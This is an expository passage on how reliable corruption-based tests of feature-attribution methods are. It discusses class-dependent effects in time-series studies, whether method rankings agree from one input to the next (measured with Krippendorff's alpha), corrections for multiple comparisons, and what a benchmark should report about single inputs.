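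A difference between classes can also arise without a fault in the model. Suppose two classes are equally common, every class 1 series contains one short pattern, and class 0 series contain none. Noise covers a random tenth of a series, and no pattern is visible in the rest. An ideal classifier then gives class 1 a probability of $0.1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.09$. If it was certain about the intact series, its score for the correct class drops by 0.91 for a class 1 series whose pattern is covered, but by only 0.09 for a class 0 series. The evidence for class 0 is the absence of a pattern, which a tester can't remove by covering parts of the series. Testing it requires adding something, as Bach and colleagues did with the blank areas around handwritten digits.

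AUC Difference, which Papadeas and colleagues also used, partly does this. It takes its replacement values from the class average to which the model gives the lowest probability of the sample's predicted class. Corruption therefore pushes each sample away from its own class, but a large drop may then reflect added evidence for another class. The method also needs the class averages to differ. In the synthetic data of Turbé and colleagues, the informative waves appear at random positions and with varying frequencies, so the two averages would probably be almost the same.

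### What causes the class differences

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), the same group (Baer, Grau and colleagues) looked for the cause by generating eight two-class datasets with known patterns and 150 time steps per series. Each series is random noise with one pattern added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The pattern is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in four of the datasets, and twice as long in the other four. They again used ResNet and InceptionTime, with three attribution methods and either zero or noise as the replacement value.

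Class differences appeared in almost all the datasets, so a simple difference in strength or length is enough to produce them. But the degradation score often disagreed with a direct measure of how well the attributions matched the pattern's position. Averaged over networks and methods, the attributions matched the position better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Within each class and dataset, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

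Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods really perform differently on different classes and that the two measures capture different things. They rule out a bias in the classifiers because all but one of the networks were at least 90% accurate. But that accuracy was measured on intact series, and a network that classifies those accurately can still assign corrupted ones to a default class.

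Some of their detailed results suggest that the networks are part of the cause. The table shows results for Integrated Gradients with zero replacement on the dataset with short and long sine waves. The match score is 0 for a random attribution and 1 for a perfect one.

| Network | Match, class 0 | Match, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 | −0.03 |
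| InceptionTime | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

With the ResNet, the attributions matched the wave about equally poorly in both classes, but the degradation scores were 0.74 for one class and −0.03 for the other. With InceptionTime, the gap between the two classes' scores nearly disappeared. Both networks were more than 99% accurate on this dataset, so accuracy doesn't explain why their results differed.

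This is one of many combinations, and others are less clear. The match score is also imperfect, since a network may need only part of a wave. Counting how often the networks predict each class after random corruption would test the default-class explanation more directly, but neither study does this.

A separate group, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), has since reported similar concerns in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. They tested 23 replacement methods and five architectures on five datasets, including FordA, FordB and Wafer. They write that the suitability of a replacement method "can even depend on the sample class", and warn that a good average may come from one class alone.

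They recommend using several replacement methods and giving more weight to those that produce a high score for the best attribution method. But they compute these scores over the whole dataset, so a replacement that works very well for one class can get more weight than one that works moderately well for both. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), which describes software for generating synthetic test data, cites the class differences as a reason not to rely on corruption tests alone.

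Turbé and colleagues trained their networks on noise, but none of these time-series studies did. Such training should weaken a default class that comes from unfamiliar noise, because the network sees the same noise in both classes. Sridhar and colleagues provide some support for this from images. After they fine-tuned their brain-scan network on randomly masked scans, its shift towards one class was only 0.0007. Training on noise would not help when one class is defined by the absence of a pattern, because even an ideal classifier would then respond unequally.

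## Whether the ranking of methods holds from one input to the next

Even among samples of the same class, the method with the best average can give the worse map for a particular input. That matters little to a developer choosing a default method for a whole application, but a lot to the clinician with a single electrocardiogram. Three invented samples show how it can happen:

| Sample | Drop with method A | Drop with method B | Difference |
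|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.37 | +0.13 |

Method A has the larger mean drop, but method B causes the larger drop on two of the three samples. Wei and colleagues' skewness and kurtosis scores would not show this, because they summarize each method's drops separately, without matching them by sample.

### A test on 10,000 photographs

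Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied this problem with one convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images:

- sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient at each pixel
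- gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the layers and produces only positive relevance
- DeepSHAP, another name for DeepLiftShap.

They added an edge detector as a control. It highlights outlines in the photograph and doesn't use the network at all.

They corrupted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, one at a time, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. They replaced each pixel with either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour. They scored the results with AOPC, the average fall in probability over the steps, and ran 100 random orders for comparison.

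In top-first order, gradient times input ranked first with the mean colour and DeepSHAP ranked first with random colours. Bottom-first order reversed the ranking with either replacement value. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition did best, even though an edge map contains no information about the network. DeepSHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge-like maps give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network uses. The second involves negative relevance. For gradient times input and DeepSHAP, bottom-first order began with the pixels of most negative relevance, whose corruption should raise the probability. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so on those images the probability could hardly rise.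 On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, both methods did better than random order. Turbé and colleagues avoid the second problem by corrupting only points with positive relevance, but the first could still affect their test.

The 95% confidence intervals for the means were so narrow that they are barely visible in the plots, but the scores of single images varied widely. If the standard deviation between images is 0.3, for example, the interval for a mean over 10,000 images extends only 0.006 to either side. Adding images narrows the interval but does not reduce the variation between images.

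### Krippendorff's alpha

To measure whether the images agree on a ranking, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a statistic from research on human raters. Each image counts as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by their scores. Krippendorff's alpha is then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

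With complete rankings, no ties and many images, alpha is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings of the methods. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives some of the reported alphas. The last row is for a different test, which corrupts one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's relevance with the resulting drop in score.

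| Test | Mean colour, with edge detection | Random colours, with edge detection | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Top-first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Bottom-first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Bottom-first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

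The highest value is 0.48. Tomsett and colleagues note that no strict limit exists, but that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which used alpha for human ratings of explanations, similarly describes values below 0.67 as low agreement. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the tests won't rank the methods consistently on new images.

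An alpha of 0.48 is still far from random. If there are only two methods and one of them wins on a share $p$ of the images, alpha is about $(2p-1)^2$. An alpha of 0.48 then means that the same method wins on 85% of the images, compared with 90% for an alpha of 0.65 and only 68% for 0.13. The conversion is less simple with more methods. A developer might be content with a default that wins on 85% of inputs, but for the clinician, the other method would do better on about one recording in seven.

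Alpha also depends on which methods the tester includes. Suppose methods B and C each beat the other half the time, so alpha for the pair is about 0. Adding a third method that always comes last raises alpha to 0.75, although B and C still each beat the other half the time. The edge detector had a similar effect in top-first order, where it consistently ranked low. Removing it lowers the highest alpha from 0.48 to 0.37.

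Ranks also ignore the size of the differences. If two methods score 0.500 and 0.501 on one image and 0.501 and 0.500 on the next, this counts as a full reversal in alpha. Some of the low values may therefore come from near-ties that make no difference to a user. Others may come from the random colours. Tomsett and colleagues suggest these as a reason for the lower alphas in top-first order, but that doesn't explain why random colours raised alpha in bottom-first order.

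Tomsett and colleagues used only one model and one task, so they present their results as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable, not as a general finding. They recommend that researchers repeat the checks with their own data and models.

### Later studies of reliability

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended this work to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. They found that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another and that some methods complement each other, and they suggest that combining methods may be useful. Low alphas may therefore reflect real differences between images rather than a flaw in the test. If different methods suit different images, even a perfect test would produce inconsistent rankings.

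A ranking can also change when the input barely does. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer et al., 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a framework for evaluating tests of attribution methods. It makes small changes to an input or to the network's weights that leave the predicted class the same, then checks whether each attribution method keeps its rank. With three methods on ImageNet photographs, pixel flipping, which is a score-drop test, kept 71% of the ranks in one version of the check and 72% in the other. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed relevance of random sets of pixels with the drop from corrupting them, kept only 34% and 33%, about the third expected if the methods were ranked at random. Even with pixel flipping, more than a quarter of the ranks changed, so some of the disagreement between images is probably noise of this kind.

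MetaQuantus also checks whether scores respond when a large change disrupts the input or the network. It averages four results into an overall score, which was 0.70 for pixel flipping and 0.48 for faithfulness correlation. Hedström and colleagues point out that no test reached the optimum of 1. A score of 1 would be hard to reach in practice, because one of the four results is an average p-value for the difference in scores before and after a small change. If such changes add only random noise, p-values average about 0.5, which limits the overall score to about 0.875.

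The highest alphas come from a test that doesn't corrupt the inputs. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) arranges four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. A map's precision is the share of its positive relevance that falls on the two target-class photographs, where a good map for that class should put it. With eight attribution methods and a ResNet50, alpha for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes, and 0.25 on two similar breeds of mountain dog. With VGG11, the values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. Agreement between inputs depends heavily on the model and the data, which supports Tomsett and colleagues' warning about generalising from one network.

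Fresz and colleagues also computed six other scores that use negative relevance. For the ResNet50 on ImageNet, the seven scores had alphas from 0.49 to 0.85 across the four methods that produce negative relevance. Fresz and colleagues consider the scores reliable enough to help choose a method, but recommend using more than one score.

Their results also show that a high alpha does not make a score valid. Sensitivity is the share of the relevance on the matching photographs that is positive. On the mountain dogs, its alpha was 0.98, compared with only 0.24 for precision. One of the four methods, B-cos, produces hardly any negative relevance, so its sensitivity is close to 1 wherever the positive relevance falls. This probably explains the alpha of 0.98 more than any ability to tell the dogs apart does.

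Another proposal, from *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), is to change the network's training so that the rankings agree better between images. As with training on noise, the results may not apply to a network already in use.

### Random controls and repeated tests

Recent studies often compare methods on the same inputs and test whether the average difference could be due to chance. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined versions of Integrated Gradients that replace the straight line between reference and input with a curved path from a generative model. They used two networks and three image datasets of 1,000 to 1,480 images each. For each combination of dataset and network, they applied a paired t-test to the average per-image difference between two methods.

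The results for the deletion score depended on the generative model. With one model, straightening the path improved the score in all six combinations. With the other, the curved path was better in two, and the test detected no difference in the remaining four. A single average over the six would hide this. The methods may still differ in those four combinations, but by too little for the test to detect.

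Running many tests produces false positives, which is a serious problem for a benchmark as large as that of Turbé and colleagues. Its six methods form 15 pairs, which makes 135 comparisons over nine combinations of network and dataset. If no real differences existed, about seven comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05. Kavak and Wachinger use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less.

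In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), two of more than 30 tests had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce. The study therefore reports counts after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It also tests 100 examples individually, because its average over 2,000 examples could hide errors on single ones.

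Neither correction shows how often one method scores higher than another. Suppose method A's score is 0.02 higher than B's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images. On 1,480 images, the p-value is about 0.0001, which is below Holm's strictest threshold for 96 tests. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A scores higher than B on only 54% of the images.

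A method that beats random order on average can still do worse on many individual inputs. Kuturin and colleagues tested heatmaps for their detector of AI-generated photographs by measuring each heatmap's advantage over a random map on the same image. Occlusion's average advantage on 200 edited photographs was 0.176, with a 95% interval from 0.139 to 0.220. The interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 0.29 between photographs. If the advantages are roughly normally distributed, the random map does better than occlusion on about 27% of the photographs.

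Whether any method beats the random control also depends on the model. No map showed an advantage over random on an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Several methods did beat a random baseline in a 2025 comparison by Skliarov and colleagues, which corrected for multiple comparisons.

A small sample can show that a method works well on average without showing that it rarely fails. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) measured the gap between attribution order and random order on 30 sales series, drawn at random from 174,685, and found that attribution order had a clear average advantage in both deletion and insertion. Even if attribution order had done better than random order on all 30, that result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, or about 16,600 series in the full collection.

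### What a benchmark should report

The difference between two methods' results on each input is a better starting point for comparing them than their separate averages, because the model's score drops easily on some inputs under any corruption. Tomsett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 across images between DeepSHAP's top-first and bottom-first scores. A good map has a large top-first drop and a small bottom-first drop, so differences in map quality alone should make this correlation negative. The positive correlation suggests that the scores mostly reflected how sensitive the model was to corruption of each image.

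That sensitivity also makes different methods' scores rise and fall together. Excluding the edge detector, the average correlation between the methods' top-first scores was between 0.47 and 0.67. In the mosaics of cats and cars, which involved no corruption, most correlations between methods were close to zero. Subtracting one method's score from another's on the same input removes much of this shared variation. With a correlation of 0.6 and equal spreads, it reduces the standard error of the comparison by 37%.

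For the invented example with 1,480 images, a useful report could look like this. The last line adds an invented result for random order.

| Quantity | Result | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, A minus B | 0.02 | which method is better on average |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.01 to 0.03 | how precisely the test measured that average |
| Middle 80% of the differences | −0.24 to 0.28 | how much the choice matters for single inputs |
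| Share of inputs on which A wins | 54% | how often the better average means a better score |
| Share on which neither beats random order | 12% | how often both methods fail |

The win rate and the mean difference can favor different methods, as they do in the three-sample example. A developer would care more about the mean if large drops are especially valuable, and more about the win rate if users see one map at a time. The tester also needs to count near-ties separately, using a margin chosen in advance. Otherwise a method could win on most inputs by differences that are only noise.

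The random-order control shows whether the winning method did better than chance on an input. If a random order caused a drop of 0.45 on samples 2 and 3 in the earlier example, B's two wins would be between maps that did no better than random. *AgroXAI*, a study of plant-disease classifiers, reports that corrupting the regions marked by one method lowered the model's confidence in 84% of cases, with an average drop of 0.23. The percentage is helpful, but it counts any drop above zero, even if corrupting random regions would have lowered confidence as much.

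The interval for the mean must also account for similar inputs. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs from only 217 scenes. When they resampled whole scenes instead of single photographs, their intervals widened by 5% to 64%, though the order of the methods stayed the same. The same applies to electrocardiograms if several recordings come from one patient.

### Why a large drop does not certify one explanation

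For a single input, a tester can compare the score drop from the attribution map's ranking with the drops from, say, 100 random rankings. This shows whether the model's score on that input falls under almost any corruption. A map that beats all 100 is unlikely to be a random ranking, since a random one would do so with a probability of 1 in 101. With one random ranking for each of 1,000 inputs, though, about ten would pass this test.

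Choosing the best of several maps makes it more likely that the winner was lucky. If a tester computes six maps for one patient and keeps the one with the largest drop, part of its lead may come from a favourable draw of the replacement noise. Repeating the test with new draws would correct for that, but not for a replacement value that happens to suit one method. On their earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues found that the advantage of a whole group of region-based maps changed sign when they replaced regions with the mean colour instead of blurring them. They call their own rule, that a map must beat the control, "necessary and not sufficient".

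A large drop may also occur because the corrupted input is unfamiliar to the model. Even if lost information caused the drop, the result shows only that the corrupted parts mattered as a group. The attribution map may have left out other parts that mattered as much, or ranked the right parts in the wrong order.

Different explanations can also score equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift on networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Changing the stop that the gradient method ranked most relevant altered the network's decision in about half the steps. Averaged over six networks, this rate differed by no more than 0.02 among the three methods, yet they highlighted different groups of features. A planner who saw only one of these explanations could get a good test result and not know that a different explanation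 scored equally well.
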